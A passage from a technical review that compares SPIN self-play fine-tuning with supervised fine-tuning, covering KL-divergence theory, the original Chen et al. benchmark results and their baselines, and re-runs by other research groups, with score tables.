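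So far we have assumed that the model can reproduce p_data. If it can't, forward and reverse KL favour different compromises. Suppose every reply has two sentences, each either formal or casual. Demonstrators write two formal sentences 49% of the time, two casual ones 49% of the time and one of each 2% of the time. The model chooses the style of each sentence independently.

| | Both formal | Both casual | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
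|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Model with the lowest forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Model with the lowest reverse KL | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 2.96 | 0.67 |

SFT produces the model that mixes styles in half its replies. The reverse-KL model rarely produces a reply that would look odd to a demonstrator, but it almost never uses one of the two styles. (An equally good reverse-KL solution is almost always casual.) It also assigns real demonstrations a much lower likelihood than the SFT model does.

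SPIN belongs to the adversarial family, but that isn't enough to attribute its gains to reverse KL. Li and colleagues associate the logistic version of SPIN with KL divergence and the linear version with total variation, another measure of mismatch. They assume that the model class contains the demonstrators' policy, so their analysis doesn't show which compromise SPIN reaches when the class lacks that policy.

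If an exact SPIN iteration leaves a model unchanged, that model must minimise the SPIN loss, so the SPIN gradient there is zero. By the gradient identity, the SFT gradient is then zero too, whether or not the model class contains p_data. In the example, SPIN can come to rest only at the model that mixes styles half the time, which is where SFT ends. SPIN would change nothing if it started from a fully converged SFT model.

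This applies when samples come from the latest model at temperature 1 and the model gives every response a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, reverse KL can't explain where SPIN converges. A run that stops earlier may still look as if it minimises reverse KL, because pushing away from p_t can also concentrate probability on a few responses.

### Errors that build up along a response

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it continues its own text. An early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites a classical result that the harm from such errors can grow with the square of the text's length, but also newer work in which exactly minimising the SFT loss avoids any deterioration with length.

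Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that SFT's error depends heavily on whether the model class contains p_data. If it does, the bound on this error does not depend on response length, provided that the size of the class doesn't. The error is measured in Hellinger distance, a measure of mismatch between distributions that also limits how much the average quality of their responses can differ. If the class does not contain p_data, in some cases the best available model has a squared error of ε², but SFT chooses one whose squared error grows as ε² times the number of tokens.

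The same paper proves that no objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this growth in general. There is an estimator that avoids it, but it requires a min–max optimisation that is impractical for language models. SPIN applies its logistic loss to a whole pair of responses, so the lower bound does not directly cover it. But in the simplified linear models that Rohatgi and colleagues use as a test case, the SFT loss is convex, so every resting point of exact SPIN is also an SFT optimum, with the same accumulated errors.

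SPIN might still help before it converges. Its samples contain the model's own long continuations, including loops and digressions that never occur in demonstrations, and the later updates of an iteration make these less likely. But neither the samples nor the demonstrations show the model how to recover from a mistake, since the demonstrations start from the prompt and never continue a flawed response. Any gain would therefore have to come from making fewer early mistakes. In robotics, imitation learners can benefit from seeing an expert correct their mistakes, but Swamy and colleagues doubt that this benefit carries over to a language model that cannot delete what it has written.

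### Small steps and early stopping

Neither method runs until its loss reaches the minimum, so the final model depends on the path training takes. Near the start of an iteration, SPIN is approximately SFT with a different step size and more noise. When RMSProp rescales the gradients, the extra noise also shortens the steps. Two short runs may end at different models only because they moved different distances.

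The learning rate alone can matter a great deal. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO performed significantly better with a relatively low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the original SPIN run used a similarly low one. If SFT runs at a much higher rate, or for more passes, a comparison between SPIN and SFT will partly measure those differences.

The path could also favour SPIN. When a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the separator with the widest margin, which often works well on new data. Swamy and colleagues mention related effects as possible reasons why large networks learn simple functions. A short SPIN run might likewise pick up broad differences between demonstrations and samples before memorising individual pairs. This is speculative, because the theorem concerns linear models and SFT has favourable biases of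 its own.

### When a detour through a reward helps

Swamy and colleagues address the closely related question of why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually gives better results than DPO. RLHF trains a separate reward model on preferences and uses it to score the language model's own samples, whereas DPO skips the reward model. RLHF's advantage is puzzling because the reward model can't add information about what people prefer.

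They first prove that both routes end at the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward models can express exactly the same set of rewards as the policies and each stage reaches its exact optimum (Theorem 2.2). With a reference model, the policy class must also contain the relevant optima (Theorem 2.3).

The experimental results contradicted this. The experiments used Pythia language models to summarise forum posts. Reward models and DPO policies were trained from the same SFT checkpoint on the same preferences. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. It beat offline DPO according to GPT-4o, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of data varied. It also did better on the regularised likelihood objective itself, so exploiting GPT-4o's biases can't fully explain the gap.

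Researchers have tested several explanations for the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts with extra model samples barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the preference data came from one narrow source, so the improvement did not require broad data for the reward model.

They favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn the simple judgement from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches among all policies. By Theorem 3.1, learning a reward and then applying reinforcement learning gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to that smaller set of policies. The theorem assumes that the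 model can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward, and that the reward implied by the best policy in the smaller set is itself one of the simple rewards.

The advantage should therefore disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most when summaries were two words long, and it brought no improvement when the reward measured word overlap with a particular human summary. These are good tests because the hypothesis could easily have failed them, but each also changes the task in other ways.

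SPIN does not meet the main condition for this advantage. Its reward is built from the policy's own log-ratios, so learning the reward means learning the policy. Swamy and colleagues make the same point about DPO. A reward in this form is closer to a Q-function, which gives the value of each next token given everything that could follow, and learning one is as hard as learning to generate the text. In their experiments, rewards of this form classified held-out preferences less accurately than separate reward models.

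The difference between demonstrations and the model's samples may be simple even when good writing is complex. In the Southampton example, avoiding invented percentages would remove much of the difference. This doesn't by itself give SPIN an advantage, because SPIN has to express the difference by changing the probabilities of whole responses, and SFT starts from the same model and can make the same change. A separate classifier could learn the rule first, which is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations.

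SPIN may still be useful despite this argument. Swamy and colleagues cite it among the interactive methods that have outperformed ordinary SFT, and their theorem covers only the linear variant with constantly refreshed samples. They also found that using a DPO reward to select among a DPO policy's own samples could improve its win rate, although selecting with a separate reward model worked better. A policy's own log-ratios can therefore contain usable information that its ordinary samples do not reflect.

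### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can be true at the same time, but they predict different results when SFT and SPIN start from the same model and use the same demonstrations.

| Explanation | Held-out likelihood | Diversity of samples | Equal-data comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size and early stopping | Similar once both are well tuned | Similar | Tuning SFT's learning rate and number of passes closes the gap |
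| SFT memorises its demonstrations | Higher for SPIN | Lower for SFT as it becomes overconfident | Stopping SFT earlier or adding responses per prompt closes the gap |
| SPIN moves probability to unseen responses | Lower for SPIN, and falling with more passes | Old answers disappear, but variety may rise or fall | SPIN falls behind within a long iteration and may recover after resampling |
| SPIN exaggerates what sets demonstrators apart | Rises briefly, then falls below SFT | Lower for SPIN | SPIN leads if the demonstrators are better than the starting model, until it overshoots too far |
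| Reverse-KL compromise | Lower for SPIN | Lower for SPIN | The gap shrinks with a more capable model class but not with more data |
| SPIN reduces errors that build up | Similar on demonstrated text | Fewer strange endings from SPIN | SPIN's lead grows with response length and vanishes when the model only ranks given answers |
| Judging is simpler than writing | No advantage for SPIN | No clear difference | Methods with a separate reward gain, but SPIN does not |

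Three of these explanations would fit a lower held-out likelihood, so one measurement after training can't separate them. Tracking likelihood throughout an iteration would help, because it should rise early if exaggeration is the cause. Changing the model class would test the reverse-KL explanation, and repeating the comparison with several demonstrations per prompt would test the memorisation explanation.

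The most basic test is to compare SPIN with a well-tuned SFT baseline. The baseline needs its own search over learning rates and stopping points, since SPIN's settings may suit SFT badly. If the best SFT run matches SPIN, step size and stopping point are enough to explain the original gain, and the self-generated responses may have added little beyond noise and extra computation.

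## The original experiments and their supervised baseline

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on one model with 7 billion parameters and one set of demonstrations. Over four iterations, the model's average benchmark score rose by five points, while one more pass of SFT lowered it by almost one point. The rise is too large to be chance, but the SFT baseline differed from SPIN in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison what caused it.

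### The starting model and the demonstrations

The experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a model Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B for one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraChat200k. This dataset is a selection of 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection.

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a set of dialogues between two instances of ChatGPT, one writing the user's messages and the other the assistant's replies. ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions. For questions about the world, for example, it listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then questions on every subtopic. In other dialogues, the user asks for a piece of writing or for work on one of 10,000 texts from the web. The dialogues average 3.8 turns.

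In this experiment, p_data is therefore the distribution of ChatGPT's replies, and a perfect imitator would be as good as ChatGPT on such prompts, not as good as a person. ChatGPT was much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model, so closer imitation had plenty of room to raise scores. The term "self-play" also needs a qualification here, because although SPIN used no feedback from a stronger model during training, a stronger model had written every response that SPIN treated as the winner.

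Chen and colleagues do not report ChatGPT's scores on their benchmarks or the likelihood that their models assign to held-out demonstrations. The benchmark scores they do report therefore don't show how far below the ceiling the model ended, or whether it moved closer to p_data at all.

### Settings of the four iterations

Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from UltraChat200k and kept only the first exchange of each dialogue. From iteration 1 on, they also included negatives from earlier iterations, which made the training set twice as large as in iteration 0. In each iteration, they trained for two passes through the pairs, in batches of 64.

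| Iteration | Pairs | Updates | Peak learning rate | λ | Hours of sampling | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | about 1,560 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1.45 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 100,000 | about 3,125 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1.45 | 8.64 |
| 2 | 100,000 | about 3,125 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1.45 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 100,000 | about 3,125 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 1.45 | 8.64 |

The whole run took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs and made about 10,900 updates. Every iteration used the same 50,000 demonstrations, and from iteration 1 on each appeared with two different negatives, so the model trained on each demonstration 14 times.

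### Benchmark results

The main measure was the average over the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models:

- ARC asks multiple-choice science questions from school exams.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a common misconception and measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers.
- Winogrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to.
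- GSM8K asks for the answers to school maths word problems.
- HellaSwag asks which of four endings fits a description of an everyday scene.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects.

Only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer. On the other five benchmarks, the score depends on the likelihoods the model assigns to answers it is given.

| Test | Starting model | SPIN, iteration 0 | SPIN, iteration 1 | SPIN, iteration 2 | SPIN, iteration 3 | One more SFT epoch | DPO |
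|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 57.76 | 63.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 44.39 | 55.19 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 75.77 | 72.61 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 25.85 | 33.43 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 81.69 | 84.44 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 57.89 | 58.52 |
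| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 57.23 | 61.31 |

The average rose by 2.66 points in iteration 0, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three iterations. In the last iteration, the improvement on GSM8K was 12 more correct answers out of 1,319, which contributed 0.15 of the 0.19 points.

Chen and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the model's free-form replies from 1 to 10. The score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78 over the first three iterations. From iteration 1 on, SPIN beat the starting model in all eight of the benchmark's categories, which include writing, coding and maths. These gains matter because most of the leaderboard does not test free-form replies.

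They also report a "notably robust improvement" on further tests, but the changes are so small that they could easily be noise. After three iterations, the model answered 6 more questions correctly out of 187 on causal judgement, 4 more out of 250 on formal fallacies, and 11 more out of 500 on OpenBookQA, a science test. On sports understanding, it answered 4 fewer correctly out of 250.

The sample responses that Chen and colleagues print are mixed. One prompt asks whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place and supplies a text that shows they are not. The starting model and the iteration 0 model answer yes, and the next two models answer no. Another prompt asks how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours. The demonstration gives no figures, but says that current data is unavailable and refers the reader to official statistics. By iteration 2 the model opens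 with a similar disclaimer, but then forecasts growth of 2.3% a year and attributes the figure to a 2019 report by PwC. The model had no way to look up such a report, so it may well have invented the figure.

### Two tests supply most of the gain

Between the starting model and iteration 3, GSM8K rose by 12.2 points and TruthfulQA by 11.2, which together account for about 78% of the net gain. ARC rose by 5.5 and HellaSwag by 2.7, while MMLU fell by 0.9 and Winogrande by 0.5. The average rose by 5.0 points across all six benchmarks and by 1.7 across the four other than GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

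The GSM8K gain represents 161 more problems solved, too many to be a fluke of a small test, but it is harder to say what else it represents. None of UltraChat's three categories is about solving maths problems, and SPIN added no new demonstrations. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, cites SPIN among methods that typically do little for reasoning. In February 2024 a user of the SPIN code opened an issue on the project's GitHub page about possible reasons for the jump on exactly these two tests.

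The speed of the change is a clue. In a separate experiment Chen and colleagues trained for a single epoch on 14,000, 26,000 or 50,000 pairs, and the average rose from 58.14 to 59.55, 60.16 and 60.83. The smallest of these runs made only about 220 updates at a very low learning rate. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics in that time, but it could learn to make better use of what it already knows, for instance by setting out its working or finishing with a clear answer. (The experiment can't separate the value of more data from that of more updates, because the two increased together.)

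The TruthfulQA and ARC results are also evidence against the idea that SPIN helps mainly by reducing errors that build up as the model continues its own text. In these tests the model only assigns likelihoods to fixed answers, so reducing those errors should make little difference, yet the scores rose by 11.2 and 5.5 points, respectively. Some of the GSM8K and MT-Bench gains could still come from fewer accumulated errors, but something else must have raised the other scores.

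### The comparison with preference training

Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a model trained with DPO from the same SFT checkpoint, on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. The DPO model averaged 61.31. SPIN was half a point behind it after iteration 0 and 0.8 points ahead after iteration 1. Adding DPO after SPIN's last iteration raised the reported average further, to 64.05, although the six scores printed for that model average 64.74.

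This is an achievement for a method that needs no preference labels, but it doesn't settle whether self-play can improve on SFT, because DPO trained on a new set of responses and the two models were not learning from the same demonstrations.

TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for about 96% of DPO's net gain too, and DPO's TruthfulQA score of 55.19 is almost identical to SPIN's 55.17 after iteration 1. SFT on UltraChat barely changed that score. If SPIN improved on TruthfulQA because it imitated UltraChat's replies more closely, it would be a strange coincidence for DPO to reach almost the same score by training on other responses. A more likely cause is something that SPIN and DPO share, such as a loss that makes some responses less likely and others more likely. Alternatively, the starting model may have been unusually weak on these two tests, so that many kinds of further training would have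 helped.

On MT-Bench the order is reversed. *Zephyr* (2023), which introduced this DPO recipe, gives its main model a score of 7.34, well above SPIN's 6.78. A version trained with one epoch of SFT and then one of DPO scored 7.00. The main model may not be the one in Chen and colleagues' table, since its published MMLU score is about three points higher. But the claim that SPIN matches preference training is clearly better supported by the leaderboard results than by MT-Bench's open-ended conversations.

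### What the SFT control matched

Chen and colleagues ran two SFT baselines. In one, they trained the same starting model on UltraChat200k for one more epoch, and its average benchmark score fell from 58.14 to 57.23. MMLU fell by 3.0 points and ARC by 2.7, which together account for the whole decline. Winogrande rose by 1.6.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k for three epochs. The average benchmark score was 59.04 after the first epoch, 59.82 after the second and 59.27 after the third. They concluded that SFT had reached its limit, since neither extra epoch raised the score by a full point above its level after the first.

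The two baselines differ by 0.9 points where they should match, since the starting model and the first epoch of the three-epoch run are both Mistral-7B after one pass through UltraChat200k. That difference is as large as the decline in the first baseline. The size of SPIN's lead therefore depends on the baseline used. SPIN's final model is 5.9 points ahead of the model with one more SFT epoch, but only 3.3 ahead of the best SFT score in the paper, 59.82. The single-epoch SPIN run on 50,000 pairs is 1.0 ahead of that best score.

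The SFT control started from the same model as SPIN and drew on the same collection of dialogues. It had the advantage of access to all of UltraChat200k, while SPIN used a quarter of the prompts and only the first exchange of each dialogue. If the number of different demonstrations had been the main constraint, SFT should have outperformed SPIN.

Almost everything else was different or is unknown. Chen and colleagues give no learning rate or optimiser for their SFT runs. A natural guess is that they reused the recipe that produced the starting model. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full* page lists a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the Adam optimiser and 1,090 updates in batches of 128. It is slightly uncertain whether these settings match the starting model's, because Hugging Face retrained the model on 10 January 2024, about a week after the SPIN paper appeared. Chen and colleagues note on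 their code page that they used the older version, which had an older configuration.

| | SPIN, four iterations | One more SFT epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50,000, first exchange only | UltraChat200k, probably with later exchanges |
| Times each demonstration appears | 14 | 1 |
| Updates | about 10,900 | about 1,090, if Hugging Face's recipe applies |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, then 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵, if Hugging Face's recipe applies |
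| Optimiser | RMSProp | Adam, if Hugging Face's recipe applies |
| Responses sampled from the model | 200,000 | none |

The learning rate is the most worrying difference. If the control used Hugging Face's recipe, its peak rate was 40 times SPIN's highest. Both optimisers rescale the gradient, so the sum of the learning rates over all updates is a crude measure of how far training can move the parameters. This sum would be about seven times as large for the single SFT epoch as for all four SPIN iterations together. MMLU and ARC both depend on knowledge from pretraining, so one would expect scores on them to fall, as they did, if training disturbed the model too much. SFT with a lower learning rate might have avoided this decline.

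The plateau after one epoch also doesn't look like a general property of SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026) found that in most of its experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples gave better results than training for one epoch on all of them. This is a good reason not to treat two or three points on a single SFT curve as the limit of the method. The experiments used other models and datasets, though, so they don't show that Chen and colleagues' baseline was badly tuned.

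SPIN also used far more computation than the control. Chen and colleagues write that its fine-tuning step takes as much computation as SFT and that sampling is the only overhead. This can be true per response but not per demonstration, because every SPIN pair contains two responses, and computing the loss requires the likelihood of both under the frozen reference model as well as under the model in training. On top of this, SPIN made about ten times as many updates as the control.

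The experiment shows that repeating ordinary SFT was not a substitute for SPIN. Someone with this checkpoint and these dialogues, whose only alternative was another standard epoch, would have been right to choose SPIN. But the experiment doesn't show that the self-generated negatives were responsible for the improvement. At the start of an iteration, SPIN's average gradient points in the same direction as SFT's, so the obvious control is SFT on the same 50,000 first exchanges, with RMSProp, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the same number of updates. Chen and colleagues did not report such a run. If its score had also stayed near 58, the case for the negatives would be strong.

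### Fresh negatives or a fresh start

Chen and colleagues' best evidence for self-play comes from comparing longer training at iteration 0 with moving on to iteration 1. They continued iteration 0 for five epochs on the original 50,000 pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and the scores then levelled off without declining. The model never matched the iteration 1 model on ARC, TruthfulQA or the overall average. They conclude that a single iteration has a limit and that the model has to generate new responses to get past it.

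This comparison is much fairer than the one with SFT, because both runs use the same demonstrations, loss, optimiser and peak learning rate. The number of updates is also fairly close, at about 3,900 for five epochs of iteration 0 and about 4,700 for two epochs of iteration 0 followed by two of iteration 1. The scores had levelled off well before the fifth epoch, so the extra 800 updates probably don't explain the difference.

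But besides replacing the negatives, a new iteration makes the current model the reference, which resets all log-ratio rewards to zero. Pairs that the model had already learned to separate, and that barely influenced the gradient anymore, regain their full weight. The learning rate also warms up again from zero. These changes could let a stalled run improve again even with the old responses.

Iteration 1 also gave every demonstration two negatives instead of one, and a second sample from the starting model might have helped as much as a sample from the improved one. Two extra runs could have separated these effects. One would reset the reference model and the learning rate but keep the 50,000 old negatives. The other would do the same and add 50,000 new samples from the starting model. The gain would clearly depend on self-play, meaning the use of negatives from the improved model, only if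 iteration 1 beat both runs.

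## Re-runs of the original method by other groups

Since 2024, four other groups have published results from training models with SPIN. It usually improved their starting models, though by less than in the original paper, and scores tended to peak at iteration 2 and then slip. More importantly, one other group found that further SFT raised its starting model's average score by 3.45 points, more than SPIN did. Chen and colleagues had found that one more epoch of SFT lowered the average score of the same kind of model by almost a point.

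### The runs and their scores

Most of the re-runs were baselines for methods meant to replace SPIN. Wang and colleagues compared SPIN with their method SPACE in 2025 and with T-SPIN in a second paper in 2026. Liao and colleagues compared it with IRIS. All three papers used 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat200k and ran five iterations, one more than Chen and colleagues ran. The starting models were Zephyr (the SFT checkpoint from the original experiments), Mistral-7B (the base model Hugging Face used to make Zephyr) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (a smaller model Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions).

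Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a single iteration of the method, starting from Mistral-7B. Alami and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The three papers on replacements average ten tests. Four are GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and Winogrande, from the original six. The others include several new ones:

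- IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". It measures how often the model complies.
- BBH is a set of 23 difficult tasks in logic, language and general knowledge.
- GPQA asks 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.
- MATH consists of competition problems.
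- MUSR asks questions that take several steps of reasoning about stories of roughly 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries.

The SPACE average includes ARC and TruthfulQA, while the T-SPIN and IRIS averages include MATH and MUSR instead, so the SPACE average is not comparable with the other two.

| Source | Starting model | Tests | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 | SFT from the same start |
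|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SPACE | Zephyr | Ten, with ARC and TruthfulQA | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 | None |
| Wang and colleagues, SPACE | Mistral-7B | Same ten | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 | Plotted without figures |
| Wang and colleagues, T-SPIN | Zephyr | Ten, with MATH and MUSR | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 | 40.65 (50,000 examples), 42.01 (200,000) |
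| Wang and colleagues, T-SPIN | Mistral-7B | Same ten | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 | 44.17 (200,000) |
| Liao and colleagues | Zephyr | Same ten | 38.35 | 40.08 | 39.77 | 41.17 | 40.77 | about 40.3 | 41.99 (200,000) |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Same ten | 50.19 | 52.58 | 52.39 | 53.88 | 53.22 | 53.11 | 52.19 (200,000) |
| Shen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | Not given | 7.04 | – | – | – | – | 6.77 (their own), 6.64 (Hugging Face's) |
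| Alami and colleagues | Gemma-2B, 50,000 examples, then 100,000 | MT-Bench | Charts only | Charts only | Charts only | Charts only | – | – | None |

In the charts by Alami and colleagues, the models from iterations 1 and 2 do better than the iteration 0 model at reasoning and role-play, while scores for maths, coding and extraction barely change.

### How many separate results these are

The table has eight rows but fewer than eight independent results. All six SPACE researchers are also among the seven who wrote T-SPIN, and at iteration 2 the two papers' Zephyr runs have identical scores, to two decimal places, on all eight tests they share. The scores differ at iterations 0 and 1. After iteration 1, for example, the GSM8K score is 31.08 in one paper and 32.47 in the other. Each model is trained from the one before, so two runs that differ at iteration 1 should not agree exactly at iteration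 2. One paper probably reused a result from the other.

Liao and colleagues' Zephyr run is also hard to count as a separate confirmation. They describe it as their own, with a different prompt format from the T-SPIN paper's. Yet over the first three iterations, all 30 of its scores are within 0.35 points of the corresponding T-SPIN scores. The two papers' scores for the untrained Zephyr differ by as much as 0.9 points, although both groups started from the same published model. Training adds randomness, so one would expect the scores to differ more after training, but they differ less, and neither paper explains why.

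None of the groups reports how much its scores vary across training runs. Some of Wang and colleagues' scores must be averages, because they report 42.25% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, and no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage (557 would give 42.23% and 558 would give 42.30%). They don't explain what they averaged.

The groups also have different interests in how well SPIN performs. Wang et al., Liao et al. and Alami et al. all propose changes to SPIN, so a weak SPIN baseline makes their changes look better. NVIDIA distributes software that includes SPIN, so it has an interest in showing that SPIN works.

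### How much of the original gain returned

The SPACE run on Zephyr is the closest to a replication, because its ten tests include all six from the original paper. Averaging only those six gives this comparison:

| | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, SPACE | 57.39 | 59.24 | 60.46 | 61.18 | 60.58 | 60.21 |

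By iteration 2, the re-run had gained 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 in the original. Scores rose by 10.8 points on GSM8K and 8.1 on TruthfulQA, which together accounted for 83% of the net gain, much as in the original run. Wang and colleagues had no reason to favor SPIN, so this is good evidence that the method raises Zephyr's scores on these tests.

SPIN improved Mistral-7B much less. Its best iteration scored 0.9 points above the starting model in the SPACE paper and 0.1 points above it in the T-SPIN paper. Mistral-7B did not already answer like the demonstrators, so that doesn't explain the small gains. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt includes a news story and asks which song a singer dedicated to his grandfather. The demonstration names the song in a full sentence, while Mistral-7B replies with a numbered list of four song titles. A model can easily learn to tell such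 responses apart, but that won't necessarily help it on tests that mostly score supplied answers.

The contrast between the two models also casts doubt on the gain on GSM8K. By the T-SPIN paper's measurements, the SFT that turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr made it considerably worse:

| | Mistral-7B | Zephyr | Zephyr after SPIN, iter. 2 | Zephyr after more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.68 | 25.85 | 36.62 | 42.25 |
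| IFEval | 23.63 | 2.76 | 14.46 | 19.31 |
| Average of ten tests | 42.51 | 38.56 | 41.14 | 42.01 |

SPIN raised Zephyr's GSM8K score by 10.8 points but left it just below that of Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr came from. Zephyr's average score also stayed below Mistral-7B's in all five iterations. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore be the recovery of an ability that Zephyr's first round of SFT had suppressed.

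On TruthfulQA, by contrast, Zephyr had no loss to recover, since the SPACE paper reports 43.67 for Zephyr and 42.62 for Mistral-7B before SPIN. SPIN still raised Zephyr to about 52 and Mistral-7B to between 44 and 48.

### Continued SFT raised the scores this time

In the original experiment, one more epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k slightly lowered Zephyr's average and GSM8K scores. In the T-SPIN paper, SFT on the same dataset raised the average from 38.56 to 42.01 and GSM8K from 25.85 to 42.25.

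The different choice of tests can't explain this conflict. Both averages include GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and Winogrande, and on all four the change has the opposite sign in the two papers:

| Change after more SFT | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | −0.9 | −1.2 | −3.0 | +1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, T-SPIN | +16.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −1.0 |

Wang and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, compared with one in the original. Neither group gives a learning rate for SFT, and a lower rate in the T-SPIN experiments could explain why MMLU did not fall. The checkpoint or the scoring must also have differed, since Zephyr's MMLU score before further training is 60.92 in one paper and 56.90 in the other. The published details are not enough to say which of these differences mattered.

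GSM8K and IFEval account for 95% of the new SFT gain, and scores on the other eight tests rose by an average of only 0.2 points. As with SPIN's original gain on GSM8K, the training is more likely to have improved the model's use of its existing knowledge than to have added new mathematical knowledge.

In Wang and colleagues' paper, Zephyr gained 16.4 points on GSM8K with SFT alone, compared with 10.8 in their best SPIN iteration and 12.2 in the original run. This weakens the case that self-play caused the original GSM8K gain. One successful SFT run is enough to show that self-generated negatives aren't necessary, whereas a failed run might only have reflected poor settings. The result also runs against the interests of Wang and colleagues, because they argue for self-play and a weak SFT baseline would have helped their case.

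In the original run, SPIN raised the score where SFT had failed to. But SPIN's first updates point in the same average direction as SFT's, so the gain could have come from training on the demonstrations in small enough steps rather than from the contrast with the model's own answers.

This argument has two gaps. The SFT run used 200,000 demonstrations, four times as many as SPIN, and Wang and colleagues do not give a separate GSM8K score for SFT on 50,000. They do report that the average score rose by 2.1 points with the smaller set. Scores on the other tests hardly changed with the full set, so GSM8K and IFEval probably account for most of the 2.1-point rise too.

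The other, larger gap is that the T-SPIN paper omits ARC and TruthfulQA, two of the three tests on which SPIN gained most in the original run. Only Chen and colleagues have published scores for continued SFT on these two tests, and in their run ARC fell and TruthfulQA barely changed. Two groups have now found that SPIN improves TruthfulQA, and nobody has matched that gain with SFT. The gain is therefore better evidence than the GSM8K results that self-play adds something. It doesn't show that SPIN matches the demonstrations more closely, though, because DPO produced the same gain from different data.

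### SPIN and SFT on the same 50,000 demonstrations

The T-SPIN paper also allows the equal-data comparison that the original lacked. After two passes of SFT on 50,000 demonstrations, Zephyr averaged 40.65. Wang and colleagues set this figure beside T-SPIN's, which was higher, but not beside SPIN's. Their SPIN run started from the same model and apparently used the same 50,000 demonstrations. Compared with SFT, it was

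- 0.58 points behind after iteration 0,
- 0.81 behind after iteration 1,
- 0.49 ahead after iteration 2,
- 0.27 ahead after iteration 3,
- 0.03 behind after iteration 4.

The two methods are practically tied. SPIN leads only if one picks the iteration by its test scores, and by iteration 2 it had used 150,000 sampled responses and three rounds of training. Wang and colleagues give no sign of having searched for the best learning rate for either method, so better tuning could still put either one in the lead.

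SFT on all 200,000 demonstrations beat SPIN's best iteration on both 7-billion-parameter models, by 0.9 points on Zephyr and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. Liao and colleagues write that all the self-play methods they tested surpass SFT on Zephyr, but in their results SPIN peaks at 41.17 and SFT reaches 41.99. SFT had four times as much data as SPIN in these comparisons, so they are weak evidence about which method learns more from each demonstration.

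### Rise and decline across iterations

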